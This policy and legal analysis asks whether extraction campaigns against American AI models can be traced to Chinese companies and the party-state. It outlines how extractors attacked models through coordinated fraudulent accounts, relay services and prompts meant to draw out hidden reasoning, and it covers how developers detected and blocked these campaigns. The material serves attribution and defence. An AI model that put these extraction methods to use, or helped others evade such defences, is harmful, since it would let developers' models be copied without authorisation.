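The WTO's Appellate Body overturned that ruling in June 2005. It said that a government entrusts a private body when it gives that body responsibility for something, and directs a private body when it exercises its authority over that body. A formal command is not necessary, but encouragement or a side effect of ordinary regulation is not enough. The Appellate Body expected most cases to involve some form of threat or inducement. It also found that the panel had wrongly tested pieces of evidence separately when Commerce had relied on them together. Several facts, such as a meeting or a shareholding, may together support an inference that none of them supports alone.

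The Appellate Body did not itself find that Korea had directed the banks. It lacked the basis to finish the analysis, and in any case its task was to decide whether a reasonable authority could have reached Commerce's conclusion, which is easier to show than that the conclusion is true. People who cite the ruling to support the use of circumstantial evidence sometimes overlook this.

The Korean approach is of limited use for AI companies. Private banks don't normally lend to a nearly bankrupt chipmaker, and in a second dispute over Hynix, in 2007, the Appellate Body confirmed that commercially unreasonable behaviour is relevant evidence of government direction. But copying Claude is commercially reasonable, and facts that all fit a company pursuing its own profit do not add up to evidence of an order, however many there are. The approach would help more if, say, a ministry had threatened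 a developer that declined to extract.

The subsidies agreement hardly applies to extraction. A city that told a private cloud company to give an AI developer cheap computing might well be directing a subsidy, but that would show who paid for the computing, not who decided to copy a model. The duties also apply to imported goods, and a downloaded model doesn't pass through customs.

### What American lists and sanctions require

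The Entity List is the easiest of the American tools to use. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides on additions by majority vote. Under the "reasonable cause" test, a significant risk of future conduct is enough, even if the company has done nothing yet. A listing has serious consequences for the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the review of some chip exports in January, and as Just Security explains, officials now judge commercial Chinese orders for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. A company listed with a presumption of denial would lose that case-by-case review.

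To put a company on its list under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, the Pentagon must find that the Chinese military owns or controls the company, or that the company is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry, a category that can include companies with certain kinds of state technology support. Courts review these findings, though not very strictly. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the listing of the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier version of the law, because the Pentagon's evidence consisted largely of an award to its founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. In September 2025 another judge rejected the claim that the Communist Party owned or controlled the drone maker DJI, but upheld its listing because DJI held an official technology status that brought state benefits and its drones had substantial military uses. Those facts were enough for the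 list, but they would not prove that any official had told DJI to do anything.

To impose sanctions, the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat and issues an order defining whom the Treasury may penalise. That definition can rest on conduct alone, as in an existing order that covers the theft of business information by cyber means for commercial advantage. Just Security prefers a new order written for distillation, which could also reach individual engineers and the operators of relay services. It is more cautious about a 2022 law on stolen trade secrets, which may not cover a model's answers. A separate Treasury list restricts American investment in companies on the basis that they work in China's defence or surveillance sectors.

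These tools require less proof than a court does. An export official is trying to prevent a harm and can lift the restriction later, so the law tolerates more mistakes than it would in a criminal trial. American prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and under the Economic Espionage Act that includes the defendant's intent or knowledge that a foreign government would benefit. Officials may also use classified intelligence that they never show the company. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that such decisions hold up well legally but that the public cannot see the evidence behind them. A listing is therefore poor evidence of state direction, because it establishes only that officials had some reason for concern, often about a different issue.

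### No listing for distillation so far

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October 2026. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, a 15 November article in a Brown University student magazine, Hansen (2026) was still urging Washington to do so. Ten days later, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the list, but for reasons related to chips.

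Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the ground for those additions, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. In the rule, the agency does not claim that anyone diverted a chip. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says that Apex never diverted chips. This is a strong example of the "reasonable cause" test, because the agency could act against a reported subsidiary of one of China's largest companies on the basis of a stated risk.

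Z.AI, another of the six companies in the September advisory, has been on the list since January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu, because Commerce judged that its AI work was helping to modernise the Chinese military. That was more than a year before the American developers published their accusations. DeepSeek, also in the advisory, is not on the list. A senior official had publicly accused it of supporting China's military and intelligence services, and a committee of US agencies approved its addition in 2025 along with more than 100 other companies. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that the Trump administration then held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing, so lack of proof does not seem to have been the obstacle.

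The most important US measure of November, which uses no list, took effect on the 19th. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles), or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

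The control on data centres applies if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the purpose is to close a route around existing chip restrictions. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that exporters and data centres must find out who owns or controls their customers, but the control depends on whether those owners are in one of the listed countries, not on whether they are officials. The same rule therefore applies to Moonshot and to a Hangzhou start-up that has never copied anything or met an official.

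The chip rule may still hurt the accused companies more than a listing for distillation would. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its computing abroad.

### Measures aimed at the company's own conduct

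A government can also penalise the extraction itself and determine the state's role later. The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which the chamber's Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April but which had not become law by mid-November. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also have bypassed access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid training on the model's answers.

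Investigators seldom have a document stating why someone sent so many queries, so the bill lets officials infer the purpose from the circumstances as a whole. They may consider the volume and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, and whether the activity matches another model's development schedule. The method resembles the one in the Korean case, but here an AI developer can find some of the facts in its own records, without access to a ministry's files.

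The bill would require the State Department and other agencies to identify the extractors and the foreign relay services that knowingly help them. The Entity List committee would then vote on each, and the president could freeze their property but would not have to. Just Security defends that discretion because it gives Washington something to bargain with.

Critics think the definition is too wide. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes their objection that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. The wording supports their concern, since a foreign developer that paid under its real name but trained on the answers against the terms would count as an attacker. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government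 to publish a summary of its evidence for every company it names, so that it does not simply repeat what American AI companies have told it. These changes are sensible, and they would also distinguish the relay customer with 20,000 false accounts from the researcher who ignored a clause in the terms of service.

Other measures need even less proof. In its April memorandum, the White House promises to share information about extraction with American developers and help them write best practices. Uren found this underwhelming and compared it with twenty years of ineffective US measures against Chinese theft of intellectual property. A bill described in CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance for defending against extraction. Prosecutors could also bring charges under the law against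 unauthorised computer access. Just Security thinks such charges may fit the use of false credentials better than a trade-secret charge would, though defendants in China are unlikely to appear in court.

The developers' own defences seem to have done more so far, and they work the same way whether or not a ministry is behind the account. Zhou reports that Anthropic now prevents users from editing a conversation's history to draw out hidden reasoning, limits or bans suspicious accounts, and charges for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic says these measures cut the reasoning an extractor could obtain by 90 to 99 percent. A source for The Business Times gave some support for this claim, saying that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason Z.AI had missed the planned November release of its next flagship model.

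The House bill treats government involvement as a separate question. The assessment would have to identify any agencies in China, Russia or other designated countries that gave "material assistance" to the extractors, and officials would have to report the findings to Congress in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary. Because the wording refers to assistance to the company rather than to the extraction, a provincial grant for a factory chatbot could qualify. A positive finding could therefore leave open whether anyone in government had asked for the copying.

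## Tracing an extraction campaign to a company

Investigators must show that a company ran an extraction campaign before they can show that Beijing directed it. That work falls mostly to the developer of the copied model, whose servers record the requests. The developer has to pick out the campaign's requests from millions of ordinary ones and then find out who sent them. Outsiders cannot see those records, but they can look for traces of copying in the suspected company's model.

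### Finding a campaign in ordinary traffic

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts the clues into four kinds. Prompt signals are what the customer asks for. Identity signals include an account's email address, age and payment method. Network signals, such as the IP address, show where a request comes from. Behavioural signals show how a customer acts over time, for example by switching to a new model as soon as it comes out.

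A single request rarely reveals extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) approximates a prompt the company had seen many times, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any bank might send such a prompt, and Anthropic identified extraction only because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Even then there may be an innocent explanation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that each of the common extraction methods also has harmless uses. For instance, a company that has Claude grade its customer-service chatbot sends thousands of nearly identical requests for scores and explanations.

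Investigators also have to look across accounts, because each one may seem normal. Anthropic's largest known case ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and, as The Standard reports, produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, a rate a busy programmer could match.

In the traffic that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and used the same payment methods. Similarities like these suggest a single operator, but that operator may be a relay service that pays for all its accounts in the same way and serves unrelated customers.

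The content of the prompts helps to separate extraction from heavy use, because ordinary customers want answers and have little use for large numbers of samples of a model's reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The senders tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, instead of the usual summary, in the user's language. Google concluded from the breadth of the questions that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

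### Putting a name to the operator

Anthropic traced extraction campaigns to companies using IP addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata (the information that accompanies a prompt). In February 2026 it attributed campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax with "high confidence". Together, the campaigns had made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of extraction in a letter, which Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

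| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Stated link to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Actors linked to its Qwen laboratory |

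The links to individual employees are the strongest part of this evidence. A stranger could have impersonated Moonshot's senior staff across millions of requests, but would have had no obvious reason to. However, Anthropic did not publish which details matched, and a match on a work email address would be much stronger evidence than a match on a common name.

Timing is weaker evidence of identity. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Any extractor would want the newest model, so the switch supports the charge of extraction but does not help identify MiniMax. The match between the campaign's timing and MiniMax's product plans is more specific. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so this match is more convincing than one found by searching past launches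 for a suitable date. But several companies were building coding models at the time, so the timing would not identify MiniMax without the other records.

The wording on Alibaba is looser. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that the letter sent to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June describes the extractors as linked to Qwen, which could mean employees, a contractor or a data supplier.

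OpenAI reported similar evidence against DeepSeek in a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee on 12 February. In passages that The News quotes, OpenAI said it had seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, through third-party routers that hid where requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models automatically for distillation. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that the memo describes some of the methods as new and designed to evade OpenAI's defences. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft had said in January 2025 that DeepSeek partly trained its R1 model on ChatGPT.

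OpenAI was more cautious in its claims about DeepSeek as a company than about its staff. It described its evidence as "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models (quoted in Defense One, 2026), which is a weaker claim than saying DeepSeek had trained a finished model on the results.

In its February report, Google attributed the extraction attempts it had seen to researchers and private companies "all over the world", and named none of them. Yusuf Mahmood nonetheless cited the report in written testimony for a hearing of the House's China committee, listing Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of such attacks.

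The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published Anthropic's findings, and DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Moonshot has denied that it built Kimi K3 by distillation, but its staff could still have queried Claude and used the answers for another model or discarded them. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted technique, but that defense does not rebut a charge of using fraudulent accounts.

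### Where the trail breaks off

CNAS explains that a relay service can defeat the identity, network and behavioural signals. The service cannot hide the prompts, however, because the model has to process them. A developer may therefore know that someone is extracting its model without knowing who.

Legitimate intermediaries cause similar problems. Requests to Claude through Amazon's cloud go to Amazon, which promises not to share them with Anthropic. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which give programmers access to many models through one connection, may send requests under their own credentials and spread a campaign over several developers. The router has the records that would identify the customer, but no obligation to hand them over. Competition law and a statute on the privacy of stored communications also leave American companies unsure how much they may tell each other. By May,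 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had nonetheless set up a way to coordinate against extraction.

These gaps affect the published counts. Anthropic did not explain how it separated one company's requests from those of a relay service's other customers, so its totals could include some of those customers' requests. They could also miss traffic that went through another cloud. The list of named companies is biased too, because a company is easier to identify when its staff left traces, so absence from the list is poor evidence that a company never extracted anything.

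Even when a campaign is correctly traced to a company's employees, its management may not have been involved. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges a very small number for training a language model. He thinks a small team very likely made them without the knowledge of much of DeepSeek's training organisation. If so, a ministry is less likely to have ordered the campaign through DeepSeek's management, though an official could have approached the team directly.

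The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and only the accusers hold the logs. Anthropic also has a political interest, since it supports export controls on chips and argues in the same announcement that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. The announcement contains no account records or IP addresses, and its one sample prompt is an approximation, so outsiders cannot recalculate the 16 million figure. But Anthropic did share technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities, any of which could have noticed if a campaign were wholly invented. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the campaigns took place, but to treat the exact totals with more caution.

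Some of the attributions are better corroborated than others. Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same actors on their own systems "in some cases", but doesn't say which. OpenAI's memo corroborates the attribution to DeepSeek, because two developers with separate records both traced activity to its staff. Just Security treats the memo as confirmation of the general pattern, but OpenAI's observations of DeepSeek are not evidence of who was behind the MiniMax traffic.

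The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company gained. Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, assuming that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 of them. Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert worked on, used 20 billion tokens in a comparable stage of training. If the average exchange had only 1,000 tokens, however, the campaigns would have yielded about 16 billion. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the Chinese companies' gains were "substantial", although Anthropic cannot quantify them precisely. CNAS points out that measuring the gains directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the extracted data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

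### Traces in the finished model

The simplest test is to ask a model who made it. Chatbots regularly get this wrong, and people treat each wrong answer as an admission of copying. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. Google's Gemini-Pro, for example, said in Chinese that it was a Baidu model, though Google is unlikely to have trained it on a Baidu model's outputs. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, including models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the French company Mistral.

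Li and colleagues compared the models' answers and found that the ones that misidentified themselves wrote quite differently from the models they claimed to be. They attributed the mistake to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. The comparison is good evidence that these models are not relabelled copies of ChatGPT, but a model trained on some of ChatGPT's answers could still write differently. The Chinese company iFlytek gave another innocent explanation for why its Spark model had claimed to come from OpenAI, saying that the training data included widely used public text that mentioned OpenAI. When a model misidentifies itself, that is therefore very weak evidence of extraction.

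Similar wording is not much stronger evidence. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, on the outputs of five larger "teacher" models and tried to tell which teacher each resulting model had learned from. Similarity between the texts scored about 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech that a model prefers identified the right teacher roughly 50 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. That is still wrong far too often to support an accusation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), which traces individual steps of a model's reasoning, likewise claims to identify the teacher only "to some extent".

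A more powerful test compares the suspect with its own predecessor. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect texts from several candidate teachers and measure how badly the suspect and an earlier version of it predict each text, token by token. The score for each teacher is a subtraction:

score = earlier version's prediction error − suspect's prediction error

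A high score means the newer model has become better at predicting that teacher's writing. Some texts are easy for every model to predict, so without the subtraction the test often picks the wrong teacher. The method identified the true teacher almost perfectly for 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough.

Ranking the candidate teachers always puts one first, even if none of them taught the suspect model. Rawat and colleagues therefore inferred distillation only when the top candidate beat the runner-up by a minimum margin on two separate sets of questions. When they set the margin using other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students and produced no false positives in 19 trials with the true teacher removed from the candidates. When they set it without any students of the teacher in question,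 the test produced 5 false positives in 19 trials. An analyst investigating a suspected copy of Claude would therefore want several known students of Claude to set the margin.

The test also did badly when it had only a model's final answers, the situation in which American developers would most need it. Rawat and colleagues tried it on seven public models that had learned from the visible reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and it identified R1 every time. When they gave it only R1's final answers, its accuracy fell to zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide most of their models' reasoning, so an outside investigator would usually have only the answers.

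The team cautiously applied the method to some disputed models. For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ ranked near the top. R1 also showed traces of o1's habit of using unusual characters, but so did three Google models with no expected connection to o1, though more weakly. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the top candidates were the Chinese models R1 and QwQ. This does not establish that OpenAI distilled its Chinese rivals, because the researchers had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison, and they note that the Chinese models may themselves have learned from o1. They regard all these results as preliminary. One of the researchers works for OpenAI, which also helped to fund the study, although the GPT-OSS result was not favorable to the company.

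In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) designed a test for distillation with a stated error rate. They trained 50 models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same questions, then checked which group a suspect resembled. The test caught every distilled suspect, with a false-positive rate of about 2 percent. At that rate, testing 50 models that were not distilled would produce about one false accusation. The test requires the questions that the suspect trained on, and it assumes that the suspect was trained the same way as the comparison models.

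A developer's logs could supply those questions. Anthropic could give an independent auditor the prompts it attributes to Moonshot, and the auditor could test a Moonshot model whose weights are public. This would connect the traffic to the product, although training dozens of comparison models of that size would be expensive. The comparison models would also have to differ from Chen and Du's innocent models, which had learned from reference answers, because a real company's model has probably learned from a good deal of AI-written text on the web.

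Developers can prepare for such tests by watermarking, which slightly shifts a model's choice of words in a pattern only they know. The detector in *Watermark Basins* (2026) checks a suspect model's text for that pattern. Further training on clean data can weaken the signal in the text, but anyone who can inspect the weights can still find it easily.

None of these tests can show whether the teacher's text came from false accounts, purchased conversations or public websites. The company may also have used a different teacher that had learned from Claude. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* calls this "teacher ambiguity". Open models are now good enough to teach others, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT. Investigators need evidence from the traffic to accuse a company of extraction, and evidence from the model to show that its product depends on the extracted answers.

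### What this evidence can show about a government

A developer's records could show that a state body was involved, for example if requests came from a ministry's network or metadata led to an officer in a military laboratory. None of the three February disclosures describes such evidence in an extraction campaign. Anthropic told Fox News that it had no evidence that the Chinese government had directly coordinated the campaigns of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

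That statement deserves some weight because Anthropic had little reason to play down Beijing's role. It warned in the same announcement that authoritarian governments could use distilled models for surveillance and cyberattacks. But the statement does not show that Beijing was uninvolved in the campaigns. A phone call from an official to Moonshot's managers would leave no trace on Anthropic's servers, and the requests that followed would look the same as if the managers had acted on their own. The statement also predates the Alibaba case.

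Prompts that would help a model comply with censorship do not show whether the state ordered an extraction campaign or the company chose to run it. Anthropic found that DeepSeek used its accounts to ask Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid those subjects. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public has to satisfy the censors whether or not anyone told it to use Claude.

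CNAS sees another possible sign in the similarity of the three campaigns, which it says suggests "sustained, possibly coordinated efforts". A simpler explanation, based on CNAS's own account of the relay market, is that many relay services run on the same two free programs, One-API and New-API, and companies that buy access from the same market will naturally use similar methods. The case for government coordination would be stronger if the companies had divided the work, with each collecting a different skill and sharing the results. Anthropic reported instead that all three targeted reasoning, coding or the use of software tools, with considerable overlap between Moonshot and MiniMax.

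CNAS also cites a congressional finding that two large relay services send traffic over the networks of state-linked China Telecom and China Unicom. This could let the security services read the prompts and answers, which bears on whether officials knew about the extraction. It doesn't show who started the extraction, since a private customer's traffic may cross the same networks.

Google's report comes closest to directly comparing states and companies, because its analysts track both government hacking groups and extraction. During 2025 they saw no direct attacks on AI models by the state groups they follow. Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups used Gemini for tasks such as researching targets and writing code, while the extraction attempts came from companies and researchers. Fox News reported that Google had also attributed the extraction to "state-aligned actors", but that claim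 is not in Google's report. Google's finding is evidence against known hacking units doing the copying themselves. It doesn't rule out a company acting at a ministry's request, because Google would have recorded that company as private.

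## Examining a Chinese AI company's ties to the party-state

An American developer's records trace requests only as far as the account that sent them. To find out whether an official directed the people using that account, an analyst has to turn to records kept in China, which are better than outsiders often assume. Shareholder registers, procurement notices, lists of approved AI services and state television footage show that most large Chinese AI companies have some tie to the party-state (the government and the Communist Party together).

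The hard part is deciding what each tie proves. Some ties, such as a board seat or a licence, give officials the capacity to direct a company. Others are benefits, such as a grant to the company or a product it sells to the army. A few show actual direction, in which an official told the company to do something specific. An investigator can easily mistake a large amount of evidence of capacity and benefit for evidence of direction. Officials could give an AI company thousands of different orders, and their power to do so is no evidence that they gave any particular one. A proven order is evidence of direction only for the act it concerned.

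### Shares and golden shares

Chinese companies register their shareholders with the authorities, and commercial sites such as Qichacha republish the entries. In November 2026, Yicai Global used these records to identify the backers of DeepSeek's second funding round before the company had given any details (*China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*). They include the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom. China Mobile contributed about 7.7 percent of the money in an investment vehicle that now owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. If its share of the vehicle matches its contribution, China Mobile indirectly owns about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek (0.077 × 0.173).

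The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the backers include some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The description is fair, but state backing does not give these investors control of the company. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept firm control by leading the first round in June. A 17.3 percent stake divided among more than twenty investors does not obviously weaken that control. DeepSeek's extraction also came before the funding, since Anthropic published its evidence in February, four months before the first of these rounds.

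A small stake usually brings little power, but the main exception is a "golden share", usually about 1 percent of a subsidiary, which comes with special rights such as a board seat and a say over content. In April 2021 a company linked to the internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. The register records such a purchase, but the rights are set out in the company's articles or shareholder agreements, which are harder to obtain. An analyst also needs to know what the holder may veto, because a veto over news content is strong evidence that the state can direct the firm in that area but little evidence of who chooses the training data.

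### Party committees

China's company law requires companies to let Communist Party members form an organisation and to support its activities, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work. Most sizeable technology companies therefore have one. Company websites and local Party newspapers often report on these organisations, because an active one makes the company look good to officials.

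The party committee's powers depend on the type of company. Oxford Law Blogs' *The National Security Risks Over Huawei and its 5G Network* (2019) explains that in state-owned companies under the central government, the committee has considerable authority over important business decisions and the appointment of directors. Those rules do not cover private companies such as Huawei, and the legislation does not specify the committee's role in them. Huawei keeps its committee's activities confidential, which worries foreign governments but leaves them little to examine.

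A Party committee proves only that the Party has a channel into the company. It would be stronger evidence of state direction if the committee's secretary also ran the research division, or if the company's articles required management to consult the committee before large decisions. Companies can also use Party ties to serve their own interests. Huawei accepted a Party branch and shared profits with state-owned partners partly to protect itself while it grew in a market where officials could favour its rivals.

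### Grants, zones and laboratories

State support for technology is so widespread that a company would have trouble avoiding it. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha (2023), in *Controlling the Innovation Chain*, counted 173 national high-tech zones, 17 pilot zones for AI and 533 "state key laboratories", 184 of them probably inside companies. An address in a zone may mean that a company gets cheaper rent or a tax break, or it may mean nothing.

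Subsidy amounts appear in award lists, city notices and the accounts of listed companies. Z.AI and MiniMax, for example, had to publish prospectuses before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek is unlisted and publishes far less, so it may have few subsidies on record only because it has to disclose so little.

Most of this support simply benefits the company, but a grant can also assign it work. In some national programmes, officials and industry define a technical problem, and researchers compete for money to solve it. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha describe a 24 million yuan grant from 2018 for work on police drones at the Shenyang Institute of Automation, a state research institute, which ended with a prototype shown to representatives of the Ministry of Public Security. If a private company had won that grant, the state would have directed the drone project, though not everything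 else the company did that year. An analyst can therefore learn more from the call for proposals than from the size of the grant. A call for a Chinese model with the abilities of a named American one would come close to a request for extraction, while a call for "breakthroughs in reasoning" would not.

### Military contracts

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, money and people between the civilian economy and the armed forces. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. American officials often cite it as a reason to treat every Chinese technology company as an arm of the military. In the CNAS study *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) concedes that practical difficulties slow the military's adoption of civilian technology, but argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Party's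 requests.

The best public measure of how China's military-civil fusion policy works is a count of contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. At least 3,789 organisations bid, and 1,560 won at least one contract. Of the 338 that won two or more, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that reported no state ownership.

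| | State-owned companies | Nontraditional vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of contracts | $242.9 million | $100.8 million |
| Average value of a contract | $747,340 | $170,048 |

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20 contracts, and it is hard to classify. The speech-recognition company iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues warn that many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, and that the notices leave out classified purchases.

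These figures show that private companies supply the Chinese military with AI, so a claim that a particular company has a military contract is quite plausible. But well over a thousand organisations won such contracts in two years, so having one does little to distinguish a company. The number of unsuccessful bidders also suggests that companies compete for this work voluntarily, since a first contract can lead to more profitable ones that the military does not advertise. An average sale of $170,000 would also give the military little influence over a company the size of DeepSeek, which investors valued at about $92 billion in its latest funding round.

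An award notice gives the winner and often the price, but seldom much about what the buyer wanted. The request for proposals gives more detail. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of the Chinese military's requests, found them strikingly explicit, with calls for tools to recover deleted data and to generate deepfakes. The researchers think the detail is probably meant to attract commercial suppliers. If the military had ever openly asked a company for a model trained on Claude's answers, an analyst might find that in a request for proposals, but an order it wanted to hide would go through a classified channel.

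### Registration and meetings with leaders

China's internet regulator publishes lists of the AI services it has approved for public use. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) counted 302 by January 2025. To be approved, a developer must submit documents and pass a security assessment. Remler writes that the rules also give authorities access to training data and model parameters. Approval therefore shows that officials could have blocked the product and that the developer accepted their demands on content.

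The files behind the list could be more useful than the list itself for investigating extraction. Technical standards require developers to record where their training data came from, so a file might show that a company had declared buying conversations with Claude. That would be good evidence that the regulator knew, and some evidence that it tolerated the practice. But these files are not public, and a company that had bought the conversations from a relay service might well describe them as something else. Developers also do not have to register models they use only internally.

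State media broadcast meetings with leaders, so there is a public record of them. Liang spoke at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and attended one with Xi in February. The footage proves access and official approval, but it cannot show what anyone said after the cameras left. R1, the model that made Liang famous, was already finished by the first meeting, so neither meeting could have shaped it.

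### What the intelligence law compels

Many accounts of Chinese companies cite one statute, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, instead of examining a company's ties to the party-state. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand that help.

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, sees these clauses as a move from defence to offence. An earlier law obliged companies to help stop foreign spies, and this one obliges them to help China's intelligence agencies gather information. The law does not define "intelligence work", and its concept of national security extends to the economy and technology. Officials may detain people who "obstruct" the work, but the law does not distinguish obstruction from simply not helping. It also provides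 no procedure for suspending an improper demand while a company challenges it.

The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* adds that the duty still applies when Chinese companies operate abroad. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) has warned that China's security laws may also compel Chinese employees of American companies in China to assist Chinese intelligence services.

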